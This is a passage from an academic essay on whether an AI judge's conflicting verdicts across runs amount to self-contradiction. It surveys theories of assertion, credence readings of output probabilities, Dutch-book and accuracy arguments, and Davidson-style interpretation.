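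That last reason is weaker in the manager's case. Each of her runs might respond impeccably to her questions, and the runs would still conflict with one another. A human speaker who passed every test within a conversation but reversed himself between conversations would soon lose credibility. Williams and Bayne's evidence concerns conduct within a conversation, so it gives stronger support to the claim that a single run can assert than to the claim that one speaker stands behind all ten.

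On the other side, Williams and Bayne list four things that assertion seems to require and chatbots seem to lack: understanding of the words, attitudes such as belief and intention, an ability to track what other people think, and the right relation to the norms of assertion. They argue that chatbots may partly have each of these. A model trained on text may have a poor grasp of "red", which concerns what people see, but moral words such as "wrong" and "permissible" depend more on how judgements using them support one another. "Acceptable" is plausibly such a word. They also cite experiments in which researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model that tracked whether statements were true, and shifted it so that the model treated false statements as true. This suggests that the model has something like belief, though how closely it resembles belief is disputed.

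Williams and Bayne illustrate this partial competence with a toddler. Asked what she did today, she answers "Zoo!", and her father gathers that she went to the zoo. She doesn't fully understand the norms of assertion, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, but she can learn from correction. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, someone on the way to asserting as an infant taking her first steps is on the way to walking. They also classify current chatbots as proto-asserters, but they deny that chatbots are just like toddlers and take no firm position on which is closer to full assertion.

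Green and Michel, two philosophers who have written on machine speech, reject the idea of partial speech acts, holding that promising, asserting and betting are all-or-nothing. It is certainly odd to say that somebody has partly placed a bet. But a bet, unlike childhood speech, has a formal moment of completion. It is hard to believe that children become able to assert at a single moment. If assertion emerges gradually, self-contradiction presumably does too. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" and later answers the same question with "Park!" has done something that calls for correction, but calling it inconsistent testimony would be an exaggeration.

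### Respect for the listener

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models lack discursive respect, a moral disposition of cooperative speakers. A speaker with this disposition cares about getting things right for the listener and considers the listener's purpose in the conversation when deciding what to say. In a joint undertaking that depends on cooperation, anyone who benefits from a partner's respect owes respect in return, because failing to return it is free riding. If language models had discursive respect for us, we would therefore owe them respect. Almotahari holds that we owe them none, and concludes that they have no discursive respect.

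According to this argument, assertion is a way of passing on knowledge, and only someone who can pass it on as people do in the best cases can assert anything. Those cases require cooperation, which requires discursive respect, so language models cannot assert.

Supporters of machine speech sometimes respond with Freiman and Miller's example of an airport loudspeaker. Passengers learn of a delay from the same announcement in the same way, whether an employee or a computer produces it. If somebody insists that only the employee asserts, we could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and lose nothing. Almotahari replies that the new word doesn't resolve the dispute, because computers cannot quasi-assert either if doing so relies on cooperation. If it doesn't, quasi-assertion conveys knowledge differently from assertion, perhaps more as a reliable clock does.

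The argument seems weakest where it links assertion to cooperation. A man who cannot care whether others learn the truth can still testify in court, and the court can convict him of perjury if he lies. If he tells the jury on Monday that he was at home and on Tuesday that he was abroad, he has plainly contradicted himself. Almotahari could reply that the man has made no assertion in the relevant sense, and does allow that other writers might use "assertion" for a wider range of declarative speech. But the wider sense is the one that matters for a charge of self-contradiction, since cross-examiners look for contradictions above all in witnesses who are not cooperating.

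### Understanding other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches the same conclusion using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that between 1600 and 1836 rain was 71 per cent more probable on a given day if the church had prayed for it during the previous month. Prayer might have caused the rain, or droughts might have led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. The correlation fits both explanations, so a system needs causal assumptions to choose between them. Pearl holds that standard deep learning systems, including language models, start without any such assumptions.

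Tiehen next assumes that understanding other people means having a causal theory of their minds, for instance one in which beliefs and desires combine to cause actions. A system that cannot grasp causes cannot have such a theory, and so has no concept of belief. On an analysis inspired by P. F. Strawson, a speaker who asserts that it is raining must intend to get the listener to form a belief by recognizing that intention. A system with no concept of belief could not form this intention, so it could not assert anything.

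Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial and that models do fairly well on standard tests of understanding other minds, but replies that they pass by a different mechanism from ours. The Murcia records also may not closely resemble a model's training. The text that models learn from includes many reports of experiments, in which people deliberately changed one thing to see what happened to another. Developers also train models further by rewarding some outputs over others, so what the model does affects the result. This gives models more than a table of correlations, though whether it is enough for causal understanding is an open question.

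Even if models have no theory of mind, the conclusion follows only if assertion requires these elaborate intentions. Williams and Bayne note that children under three probably can't form them, and that adults often use cruder methods in conversation. Marsili's definition does not mention the listener's beliefs, and leaves open whether a speaker must take on commitments knowingly and intentionally. Someone who holds a commitment account could accept all of Tiehen's claims about causes and minds and still count the judge's verdicts as assertions, provided the judge can answer for them.

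### Moore's paradox in language models

In 1942 the English philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence could be true, since it often rains without our knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. The absurdity comes from the act of asserting, so the sentence can be used to test whether language models distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker does with it.

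Zheng, Cao and colleagues published such a test in *Assertion and Belief* in October 2026. They made three sentences from each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", by adding "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They told 12 models that a woman named Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often, Moore's "I don't believe that" sentences less often, and the outright contradictions least often. People rank the sentences in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentence made little difference in most models.

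In a new version of the scenario, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment of her own. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is sensible because reading a sentence aloud does not commit her to it. On average, the models' acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of ordinary sentences in the same classroom rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without it. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin is not reading anything, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. Most of the models therefore responded to the difference between reading and asserting, not just to the classroom setting.

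A further experiment examined how the models did this. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that Robin might be in. In some, she has good evidence that something is true but believes it is false, like a visitor who has read that a glass walkway passed its safety inspection but still expects the floor to give way. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, it rated how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said. If a model understands speech by reasoning about speakers, these ratings should match. The situations it rates as likely, given a sentence, should be the same ones in which it rates Robin as likely to say that sentence.

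Most did not match. Many models predicted that someone in the walkway visitor's position would not say Moore's sentence and would instead say that the walkway was not safe, on the principle that people assert what they believe. But when given Moore's sentence, they treated her position as a possible explanation of it. Such errors became more common with reasoning, reaching 27 to 58 per cent of the relevant situations, depending on the model family. Some models often mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers, though they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

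The study does not show whether language models assert. Its "speaker" is a set of ratings of what Robin would say, and the study did not test whether a model's own sentences committed it to anything. The results bear more directly on whether models understand the norms of assertion, which some philosophers make a condition of asserting. Understanding these norms is different from asserting, since someone can know the rules of chess without playing, and children make claims long before they could explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. The results suggest that models have a real but patchy understanding, roughly as Williams and Bayne would predict. This conclusion is tentative because the standard for a good match came from a formal theory of conversation, which people may not satisfy perfectly either.

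The classroom example is a useful comparison for the manager. Robin is not committed to what she reads, because somebody else wrote the worksheet and everyone knows she is only reading it. Nobody wrote the judge's verdict in advance. If the judge is not committed to its verdict, the reason must be that it cannot take on commitments or that the commitment belongs to someone else.

### Speaking for the firm

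A spokeswoman who reads out a company's statement commits the company to it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and some have used it to explain machine speech. Philip Nickel compared the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Nickel allowed that machines can take a substantial part in speech, but held that ultimate responsibility lies with persons or companies, or with nobody.

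Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, often no one is in the father's place, since the developer has not seen the sentence and the user has only asked a question. The objection is weaker for the manager's firm, which installed the judge for a purpose and can decide what its verdicts count for. Green and Michel describe a similar case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it produces.

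Butlin and Viebahn raise another objection. A proxy who only reads a script asserts nothing and merely transmits what the principal has decided. But some proxies are free to interpret the principal's position, as a lawyer is in negotiations. The lawyer makes her own assertions about what her client thinks, and she needs all the abilities of an ordinary speaker. A language model seems to do more than read a script, but treating it like the lawyer brings back all the doubts about whether it can assert.

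The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain how chatbots speak, but a firm can take on a commitment without settling that question. It could announce that the judge's verdict on a reply is the firm's verdict, just as two people could agree that a coin toss will decide who pays for dinner. The loser has to pay even though the toss is not an assertion. Similarly, the firm needs a policy of endorsing the judge's verdicts, and it can have one even if the judge is not a speaker.

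The firm's consistency then depends on which verdicts it endorses. When the manager ran the judge ten times to see how it behaved, she endorsed none of the results, so the firm made no conflicting claims. Suppose instead that two employees send identical replies to identical complaints, and the firm runs the judge once on each. There is a 0.42 probability that the firm tells one employee the reply is acceptable and the other that it is unacceptable. If it does, it has contradicted itself, unless it withdraws one verdict or can point to a relevant difference between the cases. The firm can make this less likely by running the judge eleven times on each reply and endorsing only the majority verdict. If the runs are independent, the probability of opposite verdicts falls to about 0.14.

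Users can take on commitments in the same way. If the manager copies "unacceptable" into an employee's annual review under her own name, she has asserted it, and citing the model only identifies her source. Marsili allows a speaker to answer a challenge by deferring to someone else's word. Deferring to the model may not answer the challenge, because the model may not be responsible for its verdict, and a second run might well have returned the opposite one.

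### What each account makes of the ten verdicts

The accounts assign the commitments in the manager's example as follows. The first two rows assume that one speaker stands behind the separate runs.

| Account | Who takes on a commitment | Do the verdicts clash as commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamblin, Brandom or Marsili, if the model can answer for its claims | The model | Yes |
| Cappelen and Dever | The model, as a full linguistic agent | Yes |
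| Williams and Bayne | The model, in part | In part |
| Butlin and Viebahn, Almotahari, Tiehen | Not the model | No, unless a person or firm endorses both |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Not the model | No, because the outputs have no meaning |
| Fictionalism | A character in a game of make-believe | Only within the game |
| Proxy assertion | The firm or the user | Yes, if the same party endorses both |

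The philosopher Fintan Mallory defends fictionalism, the view that talking with a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. We pretend that a character is making assertions, which Williams and Bayne liken to treating a cardboard box as a fire engine. The character may contradict itself, as a badly written detective may, but no actual speaker has done so. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. Fictionalism also leaves it to the manager whether to imagine one inspector who cannot make up his mind or ten who disagree.

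The proportions of 0.7 and 0.3 do not appear in the table. A commitment store cannot record them, since a speaker who asserts "acceptable" seven times and "unacceptable" three times holds the same two incompatible commitments as one who asserts each once. A judge with a 0.99 to 0.01 split would produce the conflict less often, but the conflict would be just as complete when it occurred.

If Butlin and Viebahn's argument succeeds, the judge does not assert a contradiction. The argument does not show that the judge's beliefs are consistent, because a person can hold incompatible beliefs without voicing them. Showing that would require an account of what, if anything, the judge believes about the customer reply, and the figures of 0.7 and 0.3 may matter a good deal to that account.

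## Reading the output distribution as a degree of belief

Beliefs come in degrees. Someone may be fairly sure that she locked her front door and almost certain that she has her keys. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence and represent it as a number between 0 and 1. If 0.7 is the judge's credence that the customer reply is acceptable, the 0.3 on "unacceptable" is part of the same opinion. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 30 per cent chance of a dry day has made one forecast and has not contradicted herself.

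Reading the judge's numbers in this way takes some work, because the output distribution gives probabilities to tokens, while a credence concerns a proposition.

### From tokens to propositions

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a link that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They start from the idea that a model's confidence in p shows in how probable "yes" is after a question about p:

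cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

Here cr(p) is the credence in p. The formula gives too low a figure because a model can agree without using the word "yes". Suppose a chattier version of the judge is asked whether the customer reply is acceptable. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 and other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah" and "indeed", a total of 0.07. It gives "no" 0.20, other ways of disagreeing 0.04, and evasions like "As an AI language model I cannot judge this" the remaining 0.20. The first formula would set the credence at 0.49, leaving out the 0.07.

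The second formula adds up every reply that amounts to agreement, including replies several tokens long:

as(p) = Σ_s P(s | "Is it the case that p?")

where s runs over all such replies. This gives 0.56, which is still too low. The evasions have taken a fifth of the probability although they express no opinion in either direction. Hofweber and colleagues therefore define ds(p) as the same sum for replies that disagree, and take the ratio

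cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

which comes to 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.7. Researchers who don't want to list every form of agreement can use "yes" and "no" alone, which in this case gives 0.49 / 0.69, or 0.71.

The manager's judge is a simpler case because only its two verdicts have any appreciable probability. If we count "acceptable" as assent and "unacceptable" as dissent, its credence that the reply is acceptable is 0.7. This credence is a single state, and the judge has no separate opinion that the reply is unacceptable. The credence is also not a belief about probability, because someone can be 70 per cent confident that a reply is acceptable without having any view about chances. On this reading, the judge's state need not contain a contradiction, however often its verdicts differ.

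The state is coherent only if the judge's credence that the reply is not acceptable is 0.3, and the formula does not guarantee this. That credence has to come from a separate question, "Is it the case that the reply is not acceptable?", and the model's answer may give a different value. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this. A rational believer assents to not-p exactly as strongly as she dissents from p, but they regard this as a norm that a believer can break, so they keep it out of the definition of credence.

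### What incoherent credences look like

Let p be the proposition that the customer reply states the firm's refund period correctly, which the firm can check by looking it up. Suppose the judge assents to p with probability 0.7 and, in a separate conversation, assents to "The reply does not state the refund period correctly" with probability 0.6. A model that tends to agree with whatever a user suggests might well do this. Exactly one of the two propositions is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.3.

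Probabilism is the view that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. One argument for it, which the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998, concerns accuracy. A credence in a true proposition should be close to 1, and a credence in a false one close to 0. The Brier score measures how far credences fall short of this, by squaring the gap for each proposition and adding the squares, so lower scores are better. If p is true, the judge's score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.6)², or 0.45. If p is false, it is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.6)², or 0.65. Now take 0.15 off each credence, so that they add up to 1:

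| Credences in p and not-p | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The credences 0.55 and 0.45 score better than 0.7 and 0.6 whether or not p is true, so the judge could have become more accurate without learning anything about refunds. Some credences would score better than 0.7 and 0.3 if p is true, and others would if p is false, but none would in both cases. Joyce proved more generally that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are, and that no set scores better than a coherent one whatever the facts are.

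The argument assumes that the believer aims at the truth. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to predict text has no such aim, but that further training for truthful answers can give it one.

The other argument uses two bets, a contract that pays $1 if p is true and another that pays $1 if p is false. A judge that bought contracts at prices equal to its credences would pay 70 cents for one and 60 cents for the other. It would spend $1.30 and collect $1, losing 30 cents whatever the refund period turned out to be. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The loss would disappear if the two prices added up to $1, as they would at 55 and 45 cents or at 70 and 30.

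In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this test is complete. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states his theorem that a set of probabilities is immune to Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. A researcher can therefore check a model's coherence from its answers alone, without knowing which events will happen. A model can pass this check and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that was certain every refund period was correct would be coherent but often wrong.

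### Dutch books against real models

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books, because they assign probabilities to strings of words and can give logically equivalent sentences different probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgements often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways, much as human judgements do.

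Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the problem with 15 models and 365,100 questions. They took 100 combinations of a stock and a date, showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the one that must happen and the one that can't. They asked each question in a separate session, so no model could adjust one answer to fit another. A program then searched for the bets that would guarantee the largest profit per dollar staked against the model's stated probabilities.

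In one especially incoherent case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either of those two ranges. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. If a bookmaker used these probabilities as prices, buying a bet that pays a third of a dollar on each of the first two events and selling the same bet on the combined event, he would gain about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

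The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B, the openly available model they studied most closely, was about a fifth of a cent per dollar. It reached a full cent on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The average against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, was about 20 cents. On the same scale, the guaranteed profit against the judge with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 would be 15 cents. That figure comes from only two questions, and adding more can only raise it. The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average Brier scores (taken per event, not summed as above) ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and the more coherent models were usually also more accurate.

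Small changes to the request had large effects on coherence. When Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range, its answers became more coherent. When they told it to count those returns itself and start from the resulting proportions, its answers became much less coherent, although correct counts would have been perfectly coherent. Adding a news headline also reduced coherence, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks produced more incoherence than questions about each stock separately.

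These are serious failures of coherence, but a split verdict on one question isn't one of them, since a judge that gave "acceptable" 0.7 and "not acceptable" 0.3 would pass the test. But the models in the study wrote their probabilities as numbers, and a written number is itself a sampled output. The study therefore tests the probabilities that models state, which may differ from the credences the Minimal Assent Connection would assign.

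### Coherent token probabilities and incoherent reports

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that A and B cannot both happen, and that a model divides its token probabilities among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Probability the model gives it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
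| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, and so is the division of probability among them. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will write 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, both from the first hypothesis. For "A or B" it will write 30 per cent, because the second and third hypotheses agree on that figure and are together more probable than the first. If it then buys bets that pay $100 on A and on B, and sells one on "A or B", all at the prices its percentages imply, it loses $40 whatever happens.

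A person with the same uncertainty would take a weighted average and answer 21, 25 and 46 per cent, where the first two add up to the third. The model's answers don't add up because it outputs the most likely wording of an answer instead of averaging over the possibilities.

Goldstein concludes that any system that works by predicting the next word must be incoherent in this way. This conclusion requires further assumptions. Goldstein states and defends two of these, that the token probabilities respect logical relations between sentences and that they stay spread over several hypotheses. A model could work out the average in its written reasoning and then put nearly all its probability on "21%". Goldstein considers whether a model might compute an average internally, and replies that training discourages such extreme predictions. How strongly it does so is an empirical question. GPT-OSS-120B's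 average loss of a fifth of a cent per dollar suggests that incoherence can be quite small in practice.

### Whether the number measures confidence

The Minimal Assent Connection is a formula that gives every model a credence in every proposition. Producing such a number is easier than establishing whether it measures the model's confidence.

The output distribution may only measure the training text. Suppose that three in ten writers who mention the capital of Australia wrongly call it Sydney. A model that had only learned to continue text might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 because people write it that often, and that number would not measure how sure the model was. Hofweber and colleagues concede much of this for models without further training. They say that if the text is inconsistent enough, such a model's credences in p and in not-p could both exceed one half. They also describe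 an experiment in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text and controlled how inconsistent the text was. The model's probabilities tracked the degree of inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues take this as a sign that norms of coherence apply to models to some extent, but it fits equally well with the view that the probabilities only record the text, since such a record would also become less coherent as the text did.

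Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, and that the existence of such credences is plausible but unproven. But they think the usual ways of measuring credences may give false answers even if models have them. One of the methods they examine uses the same ratio as the Minimal Assent Connection.

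Keeling and Street object that the ratio counts "yes" and "no" but ignores "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure". "Yes" is counted because it expresses an attitude to the proposition, but so does "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies deliberately, because they want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credence, and they can't do so if the hedges help to determine that credence. That aim is sensible, but if a judge answers "probably not" 90 per cent of the time, "yes" 7 per cent and "no" 3 per cent, the ratio sets its credence in p at 0.7, even though it nearly always replies that p is probably false. Including the hedges would mean combining a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with, say, a 12 per cent probability of "probably", and Keeling and Street point out that there is no obvious way to do this.

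A model may also give "yes" a different probability after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" than after "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Choosing one wording to measure its degree of belief seems arbitrary. Averaging over many wordings would be less arbitrary, but we would then need a reason to think that the average measured confidence.

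Temperature raises the same problem, since changing it changes the judge's 0.7. Confidence in a refund period should not depend on a setting the operator chose for other reasons. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, with no tokens excluded from sampling, is the natural choice because it preserves the probabilities the model learned in training. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the setting is arbitrary, but it leaves open whether the learned probabilities are degrees of belief.

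If a judge reasons before its verdict, a researcher may have to count verdicts over many runs to find the 0.7. Keeling and Street describe researchers who infer a credence of about 95 per cent when a model names the same director in 95 of 100 trials. They object that nobody has explained why a model's confidence should show up in such frequencies. In people, the two can differ. Imagine a man who wakes up on seven mornings out of ten certain that the firm's refund period is 30 days, and on the other three certain that it is not. He doesn't have a credence of 0.7 on any morning. If the judge's reasoning leads to near-certainty in every run, its verdicts are more like his than a forecaster's.

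A model's stated confidence is also a sample, so it may be "80 per cent" in one run and "95 per cent" in the next. It may also be inconsistent with the model's choices. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares the probabilities that models report in medical diagnosis with the actions they choose, and sets out conditions under which the reports could not be the true beliefs of any rational agent. As a hypothetical example, a model might report a 5 per cent chance of infection and then choose a treatment that makes sense only if infection is likely.

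The number can still help the manager decide which replies to check by hand if 70 per cent of the replies that the judge scores 0.7 state the refund period correctly. But the judge could achieve this accuracy by imitating a well-informed person's estimates, as some of the researchers quoted by Keeling and Street acknowledge. The case for treating 0.7 as a credence therefore remains weak, and it is probably weakest for models that reason before they answer.

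### What sampling does to a credence

Suppose, though, that the reading is right, and that 0.7 is also the right probability. Out of 100 replies like this one, 70 state the refund period correctly and 30 don't. A judge that samples its verdict will return "correct" for 49 of the 70 good replies and "incorrect" for 9 of the 30 bad ones, so it will be right 58 times. A judge that always returns the likelier verdict will be right 70 times. In general, sampling is right with probability

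c² + (1 − c)²

where c is the credence. This is lower than the larger of c and 1 − c unless the judge is evenly divided or certain. At a credence of 0.9 the figures are 82 and 90 per cent.

Sampling is useful in other cases. It can give someone ten different titles for a leaflet instead of the most likely title ten times, and a researcher who samples many verdicts can estimate the 0.7 from their proportions. A firm that runs the judge once on each reply gets neither benefit. It gets a one-word verdict that doesn't reveal the credence and is less accurate than the same model could have supplied.

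A judge that always gives the more likely answer avoids opposite verdicts on the same question, but its answers to different questions can still be inconsistent. Suppose, adapting an example from Goldstein, that the judge's credence is 0.4 that Ana wrote an unsigned customer reply, 0.4 that Ben did and 0.2 that Carla did. It will answer "no" to "Did Ana write it?" and "no" to "Did Ben write it?", since each "no" has a probability of 0.6. It will answer "yes" to "Did Ana or Ben write it?", which has a probability of 0.8. The three answers cannot all be true, although the credences behind them are coherent. A judge that samples its answers can produce the same inconsistency and can also answer both "yes" and "no" to any one of the questions.

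### When a credence amounts to a full belief

To fully believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Many philosophers connect full belief to credence with a threshold rule, on which someone fully believes p if and only if her credence in p reaches some threshold above one half. The judge fully believes that the refund period is correct if the threshold is 0.6, but has no full belief either way if the threshold is 0.9. The rule explains why we can say that someone believes p without saying that she is certain of it, but it allows full beliefs to conflict.

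In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, which passes any threshold for belief short of near-certainty, so you believe it will lose. The same holds for every other ticket. You also believe one ticket will win, and these 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, a careful historian believes every statement in her book because she has checked each one. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. If the book makes 300 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99, the probability that all are true is only about 5 per cent. So she seems right to believe every claim and also to believe that at least one is false.

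Some philosophers require certainty for full belief, which would leave us with very few beliefs. Others give up the threshold rule, or accept that a rational person may believe each of many things without believing that they are all true. Goldstein cites Clayton Littlejohn and Julien Dutant, who treat the two paradoxes differently. They allow the historian to believe all of her claims, because she is confident that she knows each one. They say the ticket holder should not believe that any particular ticket will lose, because he is confident that he doesn't know that it will.

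These paradoxes do not defend the judge, because they make inconsistency reasonable only by spreading a small risk of error over many claims. If some claims cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. With a thousand tickets, each claim need contribute only a thousandth to that total. With just two claims, p and not-p, one must have at least a 50 per cent chance of being false, so coherent credences cannot both reach a threshold above 0.5. The judge with 0.7 and 0.3 therefore never fully believes both verdicts. The incoherent judge with 0.7 and 0.6 does believe both at any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.6, so it contradicts itself in its full beliefs as well as breaking the rules of probability.

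### Overstatement

On this view, a flat verdict at 0.7 overstates the judge's confidence. If full belief requires a credence of 0.9, the judge has no settled opinion on the customer reply, but a bare "acceptable" implies that it does. "Probably acceptable" would be accurate. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a believer arguably also breaks a norm of coherence when her words express more or less certainty than her credence warrants. If the firm let the judge qualify its verdicts, all ten of the manager's runs could return "probably acceptable", and the conflict would disappear.

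Some philosophers, including Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst, set a lower standard for assertion. According to Goldstein, they hold that a speaker may assert the most likely answer to a question. By that standard, a model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 may assert it.

A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely exaggerates if she announces "It will rain". If she announces "It will stay dry", she asserts something she considers more likely false than true. If 0.7 is the judge's credence, the three "unacceptable" verdicts are like the second announcement. "Overstatement" therefore describes them poorly, and they would be at fault even on the lower standard.

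A coherent credence also doesn't cancel any commitments that the verdicts create. If one speaker endorses opposite verdicts, the speaker's private uncertainty may explain the conflict but doesn't remove it.

### Betting on each verdict in turn

The conflict can also cost money, even when the credence behind it is coherent. Suppose the firm trusts the judge enough to pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the latest verdict is right. The judge returns "correct" on the refund period, and a bookmaker sells the firm a contract on p at that price. In another run the judge returns "incorrect", and the bookmaker sells the firm a contract on not-p, also for 90 cents. The firm has spent $1.80 and will collect $1, so it loses 80 cents whatever the refund period is.

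The bookmaker only has to wait until both verdicts have appeared. Ten runs are nearly always enough, and twenty are enough in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. Once the firm has bought both contracts, it is certain to lose money if it paid more than 50 cents for each. If it had used the judge's credence instead, it would have offered 70 cents for the first contract and 30 cents for the second, and broken even. The firm loses because it treats each random draw as strong new evidence about refunds, when the draw gives no information beyond the judge's credence of 0.7.

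A model that sets its own prices can lose in the same way. With the three hypotheses in Goldstein's example, a model that samples its answers might price a $100 bet on A at $30 in one conversation and $10 in another. Someone could buy the bet from the model for $10 and sell it back for $30, making $20 whether or not A happened.

Goldstein notes that a model can avoid such traps if it answers every question in a single conversation, because it can adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. An even simpler defence is for the firm to keep a list of its bets, so that it sees it already owns the first contract before paying for the second.

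## Consistency as a condition for having beliefs

If a judge has credences of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p, it breaks the rules of probability. But some philosophers would doubt that it had credences at all if its answers became inconsistent enough, because they think a system needs rough consistency to have beliefs. If they are right, there is a limit to how badly any believer can contradict itself.

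### Interpreting a stranger

The American philosopher Donald Davidson came to this view by asking how we could understand someone whose language we had never heard. He adapted a thought experiment by his mentor, W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past and a stranger says "Gavagai!" An interpreter can see that he takes the sentence to be true, but his taking it to be true depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and she knows neither. He might mean "There is a rabbit", or he might mean "There is a dog" and have mistaken the rabbit for one.

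The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson thought the interpreter must make two assumptions, called principles of charity. She assumes that the stranger believes roughly what she would believe in his place, so that he thinks he sees a rabbit when one is in plain view. She also assumes that he reasons according to the laws of logic. Davidson held that a creature without this much consistency would have no language or thoughts to interpret, so she is neither being generous nor guessing how clever the stranger is.

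Suppose, for example, that the stranger denies a sentence by putting "nu" in front of it. The interpreter can discover this if the stranger usually rejects "nu gavagai" when he accepts "gavagai", and the other way round. If he accepted both equally often, whatever was in front of him, she would have no reason to translate "nu" as "not", and without that translation she couldn't accuse him of contradicting himself.

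Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, posed a similar problem about a man named Karl. As Lewis (1983) restated it, we know all the facts about Karl as a physical system and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what he means. Lewis thought we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that make his behaviour rational and that we would have had in his place. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, this includes the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. If Karl takes an umbrella, we can explain this by saying he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If we add that he believes it will not rain, we lose the explanation, because the two beliefs together would explain his leaving the umbrella at home just as well.

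*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Lewis's principles add nothing of substance if any behaviour would confirm them. Karl's strangest movements would look rational if we could invent a strange enough desire for each one. So before she looks at what Karl does, an interpreter has to limit the beliefs and desires she may attribute to him.

### Four requirements for a belief inside a model

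Davidson and Lewis started from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this too narrow a basis for attributing beliefs to language models, which mostly just produce text, may have no preferences, and cannot collect winnings from a bet. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to work out its output. The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers, but not the sentence itself, and uses them to predict whether the model marks the sentence as true.

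They set four requirements for such a representation to count as belief-like, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it succeeds, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. But accuracy on a test set can mislead. One well-known probe was more than 80 per cent accurate on sentences stating common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

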